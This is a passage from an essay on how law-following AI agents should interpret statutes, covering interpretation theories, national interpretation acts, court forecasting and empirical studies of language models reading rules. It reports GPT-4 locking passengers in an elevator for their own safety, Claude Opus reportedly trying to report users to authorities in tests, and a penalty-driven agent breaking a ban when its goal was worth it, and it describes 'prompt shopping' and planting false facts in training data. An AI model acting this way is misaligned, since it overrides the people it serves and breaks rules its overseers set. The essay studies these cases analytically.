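Intentionalism gains the most when the agent uses law as evidence, because the council no longer needs to have had a single intention. The agent can record that the council was divided, with Ames wanting a flat ban, Boyd wanting ambulances let in and Cole wanting no ban at all. Speeches by the losing side are useful too, because the losers also represented voters. A lobbyist can still plant a misleading speech, but it does less damage when the agent weighs it against other information instead of treating it as permission to act.

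All of this evidence goes out of date, since the minutes of 1958 show only what councillors thought then. Boeglin points out that legislation partly keeps up with changes in society's values but can lag behind them. An agent that wants to know what people think now should look at recent amendments and repeals. For a single park, the residents' panel may be more useful than the bylaw, whichever theory the agent uses to read it.

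### Why evidence cannot replace the limit

If law is such a rich source of evidence, a developer might drop the hard limit and have the agent weigh legality along with everything else. One agent in the robot experiment came close to this. Its penalty for each violation was equal to half a cell's width of progress, so it crossed the forbidden cell whenever doing so brought the cube far enough towards its goal. On the strictest measure, it obeyed the ban in 44.8% of runs, compared with 65.5% for the agent that ruled out illegal pushes and 11.3% for an agent with no laws.

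The agent that weighed a penalty for violations against its goal reached that goal in 95.8% of runs, compared with 66.2% for the agent that ruled violations out. Part of that difference comes from a rule that froze the law-following agent in place once it had broken the law. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty reduces violations, but the agent will break the law whenever the goal is worth enough. An agent that treated law purely as evidence of values would behave the same way, however sincerely it respected those values.

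Developers have differed on whether to present law to their models as a hard limit. *Law-Following AI* quotes older versions of two developers' instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec said that its models "must not engage in illegal activity", which is worded as a limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude instructed the model to choose the response "least associated with" illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. That instruction requires the model to compare responses, with illegality as one bad sign among several. A model that followed it to the letter could pick an illegal response if the alternatives looked worse.

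The table sets out how each theory performs when an agent uses law in these two ways.

| Theory | Law as a hard limit | Law as evidence of values |
|---|---|---|
| Textualism | Best where the words are definite, because people can read the limit beforehand and an auditor can check it. Leaves gaps open and revives forgotten rules. | Preserves the exact terms of a compromise, including its exceptions. Does not explain why the legislature chose them. |
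| Intentionalism | Weak, because few people can consult the record and the members may have had no common intention. | Strong where a good record exists, because it shows who wanted what and who lost. Says little about opinion today. |
| Purposivism | Closes gaps and avoids harsh results, but the agent can restate the purpose to suit its principal. | Extends a statute's lesson to cases outside its scope. Hides compromises and makes legislatures look wiser than they were. |

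## Does the law itself tell the agent which theory to use?

Many legal systems have rules about how to read their statutes, and an agent built to obey the law has a reason to obey those rules too. Its developer is therefore often not free to choose among the three theories on their merits alone.

### The law about reading law

*The Law of Interpretation* (Baude and Sachs, 2017) makes this argument using an English case from 1864. Two parties agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard the *Peerless*, but each had a different ship in mind, unaware that two ships of that name sailed months apart. Studying the language can't show which ship the contract meant, but a court still has to decide the case, and it does so with a rule of contract law. Under one modern American version of the rule, if one party had reason to know what the other meant, the court resolves the ambiguity against that party.

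The American law professors Baude and Sachs think that in statutes, as in other texts, what the author wanted to convey can differ from what a reader understood. In their view, which of these matters depends on why somebody is reading. If a man's wife writes "cherries" on the shopping list and he knows she wants cherry tomatoes, he should buy cherry tomatoes. But a food inspector who finds "cherries" on a label should ignore what the manufacturer meant. A society can settle by law which kind of meaning counts for statutes. Baude and Sachs hold that such rules have a claim to guide officials and private readers as well as judges.

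If they are right, a developer cannot pick a theory first and then apply it to any country's statutes. For example, if a legislature has enacted that readers must follow a statute's purpose, a textualist agent will follow rules that resemble that country's law but differ from it, so it will refuse some things that the law allows and do some things that it forbids.

A weak point in the argument is that a rule about interpretation also needs interpreting. *What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?* (Greenberg 2017) answers Baude and Sachs by separating legal standards of interpretation from the "fundamental determinants" of a correct method. Whatever gives other laws their content must also give these standards theirs. *Grounding Originalism* (Baude and Sachs 2019) addresses the related problem that legal practice is supposed to settle the method, but theories of law disagree about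 what role practice plays. An agent usually doesn't need to resolve these questions, because a country's courts mostly agree on what their interpretation statute requires, even if they could not say what ultimately makes it binding.

Some of the rules also make sense only in a courtroom. Baude and Sachs describe "closure rules", which courts apply when doubt remains after every other step. Under one such rule, a plaintiff loses if they cannot show that the statute supports their claim. An agent deciding whether to act has no plaintiff, so it can't copy that rule without working out who should bear the burden of its doubt.

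### What legal systems prescribe

Australia has one of the plainest rules on which theory to use. Section 15AA of the Australian Parliament's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* requires a reader to choose, from the possible interpretations, the one that "would best achieve" what the Act is for, even if the Act never states its purpose. The original 1981 version of the section required a reader to prefer an interpretation that promoted the purpose over one that did not. Under the current wording, which dates from 2011, an agent has to rank the possible interpretations by how well they achieve the purpose.

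Section 15AB deals with the legislative record, including committee reports, debates and the minister's speech introducing the bill. A reader may always use this material to confirm the ordinary meaning, but may use it to determine the meaning only if the text is ambiguous or obscure, or if the ordinary meaning leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or is unreasonable". The reader must also consider how desirable it is that people can rely on the ordinary meaning.

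Suppose the Australian Parliament, instead of a town council, had banned vehicles from the park and voted down an exception for ambulances. An agent dispatching an ambulance could argue that keeping it out is unreasonable, which is easier to show than the absurdity Scalia and Garner require. The agent could then rely on the debates, but the rejected exception it would find there counts against the ambulance. Section 15AA would still direct it to the purpose of protecting people. The Act specifies which materials the agent may use and when, but not how much weight to give one rejected amendment.

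The rule may also differ for crimes. Queensland's interpretation statute has a similar section about statutory purpose, but it states that the section does not create or extend criminal liability. Lawyers disagree about how far that limit goes, so an agent deciding whether something is an offence would have to decide that too.

New Zealand's shorter rule, in section 10 of the *Legislation Act 2019*, requires readers to ascertain the meaning of legislation from its text and in the light of its purpose and context. The text includes headings, diagrams, examples and format. The earlier rule, in the *Interpretation Act 1999*, mentioned text and purpose but not context. But *Ascertaining the Meaning of Legislation* argues that this made little or no difference to how judges read statutes. An agent that relied on the wording of the 1999 rule would have misunderstood how New Zealand courts worked.

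The word "context" also covers matters that section 10 does not mention. New Zealand's official drafting guidance, *Interpretation and application of legislation*, includes in it fundamental human rights, the country's international obligations and, in relevant cases, the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The way judges read statutes also changes over time. *Contextualism* (2018), an article on Australian practice, quotes James Spigelman, then chief justice of New South Wales, who said in 2007 that "Law is a fashion industry" and that literal reading had gone out of style.

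Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, following the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 lets them use the preparatory work on almost the same conditions as section 15AB. These rules matter to agents that work for governments, and also to agents that handle lost luggage, because a treaty governs what airlines owe passengers for bags lost on international flights.

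The European Union has no general interpretation act. Its Court of Justice developed a method in its own decisions that gives heavy weight to purpose. In *CILFIT* (1982) the court said that the different language versions of a European law are equally authentic and that a reader has to compare them. An agent that looks up the ordinary meaning of an English word has therefore checked only one of 24 official languages. The court also said that each provision must be read in light of the objectives of European law and its state of development at the time.

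*Sturgeon* (2009) shows how far this can go. A 2004 regulation gives passengers fixed compensation when an airline cancels their flight. Its article on delays provides for meals, a hotel or a refund, but not compensation. The court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim the same compensation, except in extraordinary circumstances. It reasoned partly that they lose time just as passengers on cancelled flights do. An airline's agent that followed only the wording of those articles would have rejected many valid claims.

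### The American exception

The United States Congress has never enacted a general method of interpretation, but it has enacted parts of one. A section of the federal code defines "vehicle" to include any contrivance "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on land". If Congress had written the park rule, that definition would seem to cover both the delivery robot and Fuller's working truck. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows only one memorandum to be used as legislative history on one disputed point. Even a textualist agent would have to consult the memorandum on that point, because the enacted text limits readers to it.

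Baude and Sachs call the American approach "decidedly impure". American lawyers do not discard a statute because its supporters disagreed about what it meant, as a strict intentionalist might have to, or because its words have two acceptable public meanings. This practice rules out the extremes, but an agent reading section 1519 would still not know whether to side with Ginsburg or Kagan.

Abbe Gluck, an American law professor, argues that federal courts do not treat interpretive method as law, largely because they give their own rulings on it so little force as precedent. If a majority relies on a committee report in one case, judges in later cases need not consult one. Baude and Sachs reply that a rule can belong to the common law without modern precedent behind it, and may take hold gradually over many decisions. Even if they are right about what law is, a rule that judges feel free to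 ignore gives an agent little help in deciding how to read a statute.

State courts have shown that judges can commit themselves to a method of interpretation. Gluck's *The States as Laboratories of Statutory Interpretation* (2010) examined five states. In 1993 Oregon's supreme court adopted a fixed order in which judges considered text and context first, legislative history only if the text was still ambiguous, and general maxims last. The legislature loosened the rule on history in 2001, but the court did not accept the change until 2009. Connecticut's supreme court abandoned its plain-meaning rule in 2003, and the legislature restored it by statute within months. A Texas statute allows courts to consider legislative history even when the text is clear, but the state's supreme court has been reluctant to do so. An agent that read only the interpretation statutes would therefore have been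 wrong about how Oregon's supreme court interpreted laws from 2001 to 2009, and would misjudge how Texas's does.

The table compares the answers to two questions that an agent would have to settle.

| Legal system | Does purpose count when the words seem clear? | May the legislative record change the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (federal) | Yes, in choosing among possible readings | If the text is ambiguous or obscure, or the result absurd or unreasonable |
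| New Zealand | Yes | Section 10 leaves this to the courts |
| Treaties | Yes, together with the ordinary meaning | On nearly the same conditions as in Australia |
| European Union | Yes, sometimes beyond the words | Sometimes, though purpose and context usually matter more |
| United States (federal) | Judges disagree | Judges disagree |
| Connecticut | Only as far as the statutes themselves show it | If the text is unclear, or the result absurd or unworkable |

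### An agent that works across borders

If Baude and Sachs are right, choosing a jurisdiction largely determines which interpretive method to use, though Kolt and colleagues list the two choices separately. A developer who gives one theory to an agent sold worldwide will have it apply, for example, American textualism in countries whose parliaments have rejected it.

Even identifying the right jurisdiction is hard. Candidates include where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Kolt and colleagues also ask who should have the authority to choose. Server location seems the worst test for a hard limit, since a principal who dislikes a country's law could rent servers elsewhere.

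One proposal is to give agents regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction. These would need to include interpretation acts and the leading cases on how to interpret statutes, as well as the statutes. Suppose an agent in Auckland sells heaters to customers in Connecticut, and the consumer laws of both places apply to its advertisements. The agent should read New Zealand's law in light of its purpose and context, and Connecticut's by its plain meaning where there is one. It should not blend the two methods, because neither place would accept the resulting reading. If either law forbids an advertisement, the agent may not run it.

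### Forecasting the court

Where judges disagree about method, an agent might not need its own theory of interpretation. It could take the predictive approach from *Law-Following AI* and act on a forecast of what the court with jurisdiction would decide, which leaves the final decision to a human institution.

The agent still needs the theories, because it has to forecast how the judges will reason. It has to give weight to purpose when forecasting a court in Luxembourg and begin with the text when forecasting one in Connecticut. To predict *Yates*, an agent would have had to foresee that five justices would read "tangible object" narrowly and that Scalia would not be one of them, but it would not have needed to decide who was right. Avoiding that decision is the approach's real advantage in American federal law, where judges follow no agreed method but a forecaster can still learn from their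 past votes.

The idea has an awkward origin, because Holmes introduced the "bad man" in the same lecture where he described a legal duty as a prediction of what a court will do to someone, and a henchman makes that kind of prediction too. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that the prediction theory has serious critics as an account of what law is, but defends its possible use by those who must act while the law is uncertain.

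The two agents differ in what they consider when making the forecast. A henchman will consider whether a judge would take a bribe, a witness would lie, incriminating files could disappear, or the President might grant a pardon. These can all change the outcome of a case, but they don't affect whether the conduct was legal, so *Law-Following AI* would have a law-following agent leave them out.

American federal courts already work under a similar restriction. They must apply state law in the disputes they hear between citizens of different states. If the state's decisions don't settle a point, the federal judge has to guess how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Stephen Sachs, Baude's co-author, has explained why it would be wrong to base such a guess on the knowledge that the swing justice takes bribes.

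The comparison also helps with whose decision the agent should forecast, a question that bribery does not raise. If the agent predicts the ruling of the trial judge who would probably hear the case, its view of the law will vary from judge to judge, and a principal can get a more favorable forecast by moving the business to a friendlier district. An Erie guess removes that temptation because it predicts how the highest court would rule. The agent should also assume that the court knows all the facts.

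However, the agent would have fewer safeguards than the judge. Most states let a federal court send a hard question to the state's highest court and wait for an answer, but nobody has set up such a procedure for software. In *Intersystemic Statutory Interpretation* (2011), Gluck found that federal courts have no consistent answer to whether they must use a state's own method when reading its statutes. The question is easier for a forecasting agent, because ignoring Connecticut's rule about plain meaning would make its prediction of Connecticut's court less accurate.

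A philosophical objection is that a court cannot settle its own method by predicting itself. If a judge on the highest court tried to decide what a statute requires by predicting her own ruling, she would have no basis for the prediction. Prediction only works if somebody else decides on other grounds, so it cannot be a complete theory of interpretation.

This is tolerable for most agents because they are not courts. It becomes a practical problem when a government uses an agent to decide claims for benefits. The agent can try to predict how the court above it would rule, but if few claimants appeal, that court will have little chance to correct it. And if judges began to rely on AI forecasts of their own decisions, the agents could end up predicting rulings that were based on the agents' forecasts.

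### Questions that no court will answer

*Law-Following AI* suggests that the most important practical limit of prediction may be that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to reach a court. For example, under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into "hostilities" must generally withdraw them after sixty days unless Congress approves. In 2011, American aircraft were still operating over Libya when the sixty days ran out. The Obama administration argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", partly because the resolution's drafters had been thinking of wars like Vietnam. Members of Congress sued, but a judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

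An agent scheduling flights on the sixty-first day would have had no ruling to predict. It could have imagined a court with the power to decide the case, but it would have had few judicial decisions to learn from. Many of the written opinions on such questions come from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, so an agent relying on them would largely have learned what the executive thinks of its own powers. The agent would have had to read the resolution for itself, and its theory of interpretation would have mattered a great deal, since dropping bombs is "hostilities" in any ordinary sense of the word.

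### May the President bind the agent?

The President can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel. The President can also overrule these lawyers. The *New York Times* reported that Obama did so in the Libya dispute, rejecting the view of the office's acting head that the campaign counted as hostilities. An executive order of February 2025 made the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations controlling for all executive branch employees in their official work.

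*Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require government agents to follow the law if that meant refusing an interpretation issued by the President. Both simple rules for such an agent are bad. If it accepts every presidential interpretation, a president can get it to treat any order as lawful by attaching a memorandum, and it protects nobody when protection matters most. If it rejects every interpretation it finds unpersuasive, a company's software overrules an elected official on questions where reasonable lawyers differ.

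A workable rule might have the agent accept the President's interpretation unless it contradicts a binding judgment or no competent court could adopt it. Human officials have similar discretion in practice, though they can also resign or complain to Congress. Under this rule, the agent would probably have had to accept the administration's reading of "hostilities", which many lawyers found strained but few thought absurd. It would still have to refuse an order to ignore a final Supreme Court judgment. Congress would have to decide who applies the test when the President and the agent disagree, because neither should judge its own case.

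### One judge and every agent

A court can bind agents too widely as well as too rarely. *Law-Following AI* describes a scenario in which a single federal trial judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a law at once. Parties would put growing pressure on judges with that power. Even if every judge stayed honest, one judge's unusual legal philosophy would spread much further than it does now.

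The American legal system normally prevents this. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties but not other judges. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court also curbed orders that protect people who are not parties to a case. A developer could unintentionally undo these limits. If its agents treat the newest ruling on a statute as the law, one district court's decision changes what they do across the country within hours, although no court has ordered it.

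An agent that forecasts the highest court is less affected by one trial judge's opinion, which is only modest evidence of what the Supreme Court would do. But the agent must not discount the ruling so heavily that it changes its conduct only after a Supreme Court decision, which could take years. And in a case that names the agent's principal, it has to obey the judgment whatever it predicts about the appeal.

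*Law-Following AI* proposes that disputes about the law governing these agents go first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. It takes the idea from the three-judge panels that Congress created for certain election cases. A random draw would stop litigants from choosing a sympathetic judge, although two unusual judges could still outvote a third. The panels would also face a question that federal courts have so far avoided, which is whether one panel's method of interpretation binds the next. Every agent in the country would need the answer if one panel read a statute by its purpose and the next read a similar statute by its words.

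## How do current AI models read rules, and how reliably?

A legislature or court that tells AI agents which method of interpretation to use relies on them to apply it roughly as intended. *Interpretation and Institutions* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2003) argues that the choice of method should depend on how well actual judges can use it and how other people and institutions will react to it. The paper criticizes lawyers for debating interpretation through broad claims about democracy or legitimacy, which rule out hardly any reasonable method. For example, nobody can deduce from the nature of democracy what a statute means by "cause cancer". A method that works well for a brilliant judge with plenty of time may produce many mistakes when a tired judge uses it on forty cases a week.

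Richard Posner's *Reply* called the basic point correct but obvious. He also complained that the two professors had no feasible suggestions for studying it better than earlier scholars had. That complaint has less force when the interpreter is an AI model, because researchers can fairly cheaply have a model decide thousands of cases with no instructions and then decide them all again under twelve different methods, which nobody can make a judge do.

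### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment. The researchers took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and reworded them as commands, such as one that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The cases were 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply in a conversation complied with a rule. To save computation, the researchers tested all 56 rules on only 1,000 of the conversations, and used the full 5,000 for the five rules that the models disagreed about most.

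Researchers tested how models read a rule when nobody tells them how. Each model judged the conversations first without instructions on how to read the rule, then when told to read it narrowly, and then when told to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which matched the model's uninstructed verdict. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, some more strongly than others, but the lean also depended on the rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most of the models gave a narrower reading to a rule against harming or offending non-western cultural traditions.

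Reading a rule broadly can make it stricter or more lenient. A prohibition read broadly forbids more conduct. But when the rule requires a response to "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security", a model that reads it broadly may count any helpful answer as support. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent built on these models would refuse too much or too little.

He and colleagues give an example of a very broad reading. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It let them out after the researchers told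 it that some time had passed.

*Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* (Nadeem, He and colleagues) suggests that a similar reading might explain why Claude Opus sometimes tried to report users to the authorities in tests. Anthropic's constitution included a rule calling for responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a faked clinical trial arguably fits that description. This is a guess, since nobody has traced the behaviour to the rule.

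The models also often disagreed with each other. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, dissent occurred in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Much of this disagreement probably comes from conversations that have nothing to do with the rule. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, the models have to decide whether a reply that never mentions equality has failed to recognise it. A lawyer would first ask whether the rule applied, but the models were asked only whether the reply complied. Statutes usually specify whom they cover and when, so the same models might disagree less when applying statutes.

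### How much disagreement is that?

He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the panel says yes and the rest say no, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With five models, a unanimous verdict scores 0, a 4–1 split about 0.72 and a 3–2 split about 0.97, so a single dissenter raises the score most of the way to its maximum. For each rule, the researchers averaged this score over all the conversations.

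They then told all five models to use the same method and calculated the average again. They tried twelve methods: the narrow and broad readings, plus ten canons adapted from Scalia and Garner, such as negative implication. On each of the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no method. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

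He and colleagues also claim that limiting interpreters to fewer methods can never increase entropy, as long as models follow instructions. That is wrong, because the remaining methods can be more evenly split than the full set. Suppose eleven of twelve methods lead to the verdict that a reply complies, which gives an entropy of about 0.41. If a developer keeps only the dissenting method and one of the eleven, the entropy rises to 1. The case for prescribing a method therefore rests on the experimental results, and a developer would have to test the method it wants to use.

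For some rules, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of interpretive method. In the study's additional results, one of the Qwen models judged alone under the different methods, and its verdicts on the equality rule barely changed. The rule was among the five most stable of the 56, yet it was also one of the two that most often split the panel of five models. A developer who prescribes textualism and later switches to a different underlying model could therefore change what its agent refuses without changing the instructions.

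### Rewriting the rule instead

A legislature can amend a statute when it learns that readers disagree about it. He et al. imitated this with another set of five rules, the ones on which a single Qwen model changed its verdict most often under the twelve methods. A smaller Qwen model read conversations that had caused trouble and proposed ten new wordings at a time. The researchers kept the wording that produced the least entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In a second version, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the methods and for staying close to the original text.

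Seven people then judged whether the new wordings had changed the meaning. The table shows the best of the wordings that most of the seven thought had not changed it substantially.

| What the original required of a response | What the new wording requires | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
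| "Respect" privacy, family and property | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce" risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one method out of twelve dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.413. After the rewrite, the average was as low as it would be if one method dissented in about one conversation in twelve.

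But the first three rewrites also made the rules less demanding. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so replacing a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it settles every case about cake recipes, but also removes the duty. Most of the seven judges did not object, but a lawyer would, because a law that requires citizens to oppose cruelty asks much more of them than a law against encouraging it. He et al. acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that the rule still does what its maker intended.

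The experiment is only indirect evidence about statutes. The 56 rules have no definitions, exceptions or case law, so they lack most of the material a textualist agent would use. Agreement among the five models also doesn't show that a verdict is correct, because they can all make the same mistake. He and colleagues treat the narrow reading as a parallel to textualism, but textualists reject strict construction, so leaning towards broad readings doesn't make a model less textualist. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

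### The dog, the guide dog and the monkey

A better test of whether models follow text or purpose uses cases where the two clearly conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, repeated experiments of this kind that psychologists had first run on people. In August 2026 they added newer models, which brought the total to thirteen. In one of their stories, a restaurant owner bans dogs so that unruly pets will not disturb the customers. Four people then come in:

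| | Defeats the purpose | Respects the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the words** | A man with an unruly dog | A blind man with a trained guide dog |
| **Keeps to the words** | A man with a naughty pet monkey | Colleagues who come for dinner |

Other stories were about shoes in a flat, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. People and models rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the visitor had broken the rule.

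Models might do well on such a test by remembering published results. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new stories to match the old ones, and gave both sets to 115 people and to four models whose training had ended before the new stories existed. In people and in all four models, breaking the rule's words and defeating its purpose each raised the rating. In the new stories, both people and models gave slightly less weight to the rule's words. The researchers had expected no difference between the two sets and couldn't explain it. Models that were repeating remembered answers would probably not have shown the same unexpected shift as people.

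In a second round, the researchers used four smaller and newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. They varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91 and a low of about 0.78. Violating a rule's wording changed the rating roughly twice as much as defeating its purpose.

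Without instructions, then, a model mixes textualism and purposivism and gives more weight to the words, much as people do. None of the theories recommends this mixture. Lord Bingham would not have applied a law about dogs to cats, let alone to a monkey, but the models treated the monkey's bad behaviour as some evidence that its owner had broken the rule.

Asking a model which theory it prefers may not reveal how it would decide such cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes a question on whether interpretation should follow the text or the purpose behind it. But Nunes and colleagues point to earlier findings that a model's judgements about particular cases are sometimes unrelated to the general views it expresses. A developer who wants a purposivist agent should check how it decides the guide dog case as well as what it says about purpose.

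### Does thinking longer or hurrying change the answer?

Models released by mid-2026 can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. Nunes and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high effort. Three showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's words about an eighth less weight at high effort than at low. The open model GPT-OSS found fewer violations when it reasoned longer.

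The study also included a small exploratory check of some of the models' written reasoning. The reasoning tended to sound textualist even in cases like the monkey's, and rarely mentioned the rule's purpose, although purpose clearly affected the verdicts. If the pattern holds up, an auditor who reads only an agent's stated reasons could mistake a purpose-influenced agent for a strict textualist.

People rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more on its words when they must wait fifteen. A model that answers with a single number does the same amount of computing whatever the prompt says about time, so mentioning a deadline should make no difference. It made none for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. But when told to reflect, Gemini 1.5 Pro said 70% of the time that people like the guide dog's owner had broken the rule, compared with 54% when told to hurry. For Claude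 3 Opus, the figures were 98% and 89%.

The four smaller, newer models also reacted to the mention of time, two in the same direction as people and two differently. This effect was much less stable than the effects of text and purpose, and it often disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt. It still matters because principals routinely tell their agents that a job is urgent. Urgency can matter legally for an ambulance, but a grocery company's agent should not read the park bylaw differently because a customer wants a delivery by six.

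These stories are easier than most of an agent's work because the experimenters state the rule's purpose in a sentence. In *Yates*, by contrast, the justices disagreed about the statute's purpose. The ratings also show only how closely models agree with members of the public, who may be wrong about the law.

### Precedent and sympathy

In other experiments, the law conflicts with sympathy for one of the parties. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated a study of 31 American federal judges with GPT-4o as the judge. The case was a simulated appeal about international war crimes. The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

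Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had reacted the same way, while professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in a lecture that "the AI was a formalist." In the same lecture, he outlined an experiment on choice of law (the rules that decide which state's law governs a dispute).

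This is consistent with the finding that models take account of purpose. A purposivist judge would also refuse to free a war criminal for being likeable, because no statute on war crimes has that aim. In the experiment, GPT-4o put settled law ahead of its reaction to a person, as a textualist, an intentionalist and a purposivist would all want. The experiment tested one older model on one case, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

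According to *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), Posner and Saran think human judges' willingness to depart from rules is partly a strength. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post that they had Claude draft, they conclude that AI should support human judges without replacing them. Willingness to depart from rules may be partly a strength in judges, who have the authority to decide and can be overruled on appeal, but an agent has no such authority. An agent that breaks the law out of sympathy for its principal is doing what its developer built it not to do. GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy therefore seems a better quality in a law-following agent than in a judge.

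### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

Some judges have begun to use models as evidence of ordinary meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a contractor whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was later hurt. The federal appeals court decided the case on another ground, but one of its judges, Kevin Newsom, wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and that other judges should consider whether models could help them. Kieffaber (2025) compares the opinion to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

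Newsom mainly argued that models' answers should reflect how ordinary people use words, because models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He was more cautious in a later case about whether a person threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained", and described models as a possible aid alongside dictionaries. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) recounts that another American judge, Joshua Deahl, used a model to test a claim about common knowledge in a case about a dog left in a hot car.

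The legal scholars James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object that a method like this neither gives consistent answers nor measures what the judge wants to know.

*Prompting from the bench* finds a gap in Newsom's argument about what the answers measure. A model asked what "landscaping" means probably imitates descriptions of the word in dictionaries, textbooks and internet forums. It does not search the billions of sentences it learned from, and people's descriptions of their language often differ from how they speak. An agent reading an old statute has a further problem, because a model asked in 2026 what "conveyance" means may give the present-day sense instead of the 1958 one.

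The same paper reports earlier consistency tests by critics of the practice. Brandon Waldon and colleagues showed on two disputes that small edits to a prompt could easily change the answer. The law professor Jonathan Choi rephrased each of five contract questions 2,000 times and found that the wording considerably affected the answers across several models.

*Prompting from the bench* tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, using nine wordings of the question for each dispute. Some wordings only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked a plain yes-or-no question, so those answers provided no information about the policies.

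These numbers make models look worse than they now are. Most of the 15 models were small, some had no training in following instructions, and people find double negatives hard too. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five disputes, but on another 63 only one wording changed its verdict. With its best wording, and a cut-off between yes and no that the researchers set to fit people's answers, it matched the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

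Some of GPT-4's mistakes were odd. In one dispute, a sculptor's insurance policy covered damage from an "escape of water", and her bathtub cracked while full of paint. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

Newer models are more reliable. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to the wording of a question than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, though they still give some implausible yes-or-no answers. Nunes and colleagues also found that text and purpose continued to influence the models' answers however the instructions were phrased. But that finding is about averages over thousands of answers. An agent at the park gate gives one answer, and its answer about a particular robot can still change when somebody rephrases the order, even if the model's average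 is stable.

A principal could exploit this by rewording a request until the agent says yes, which *Prompting from the bench* calls "prompt shopping". People could also tamper with a model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* reports a panellist's warning, drawn from work by Google researchers, that spending about $60 on expired web domains may be enough to plant a false fact there. A lobbyist could try this to get models to read "vehicle" as excluding delivery robots, and it might be cheaper than planting a speech in the legislative record, but nobody seems to have shown that it works for the meaning of a common word.

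One objection would apply even if models were perfectly reliable. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen argue that using models this way replaces a judge's decision about what the law is with a collection of people's subjective judgements, or a prediction of them (Berkman Klein Center, *Against AI Jurisprudence*, 2025). This worries me less for an agent than for a court, because an agent has no power to decide what the law is, and a textualist agent is supposed to ask how reasonable readers understood the words.

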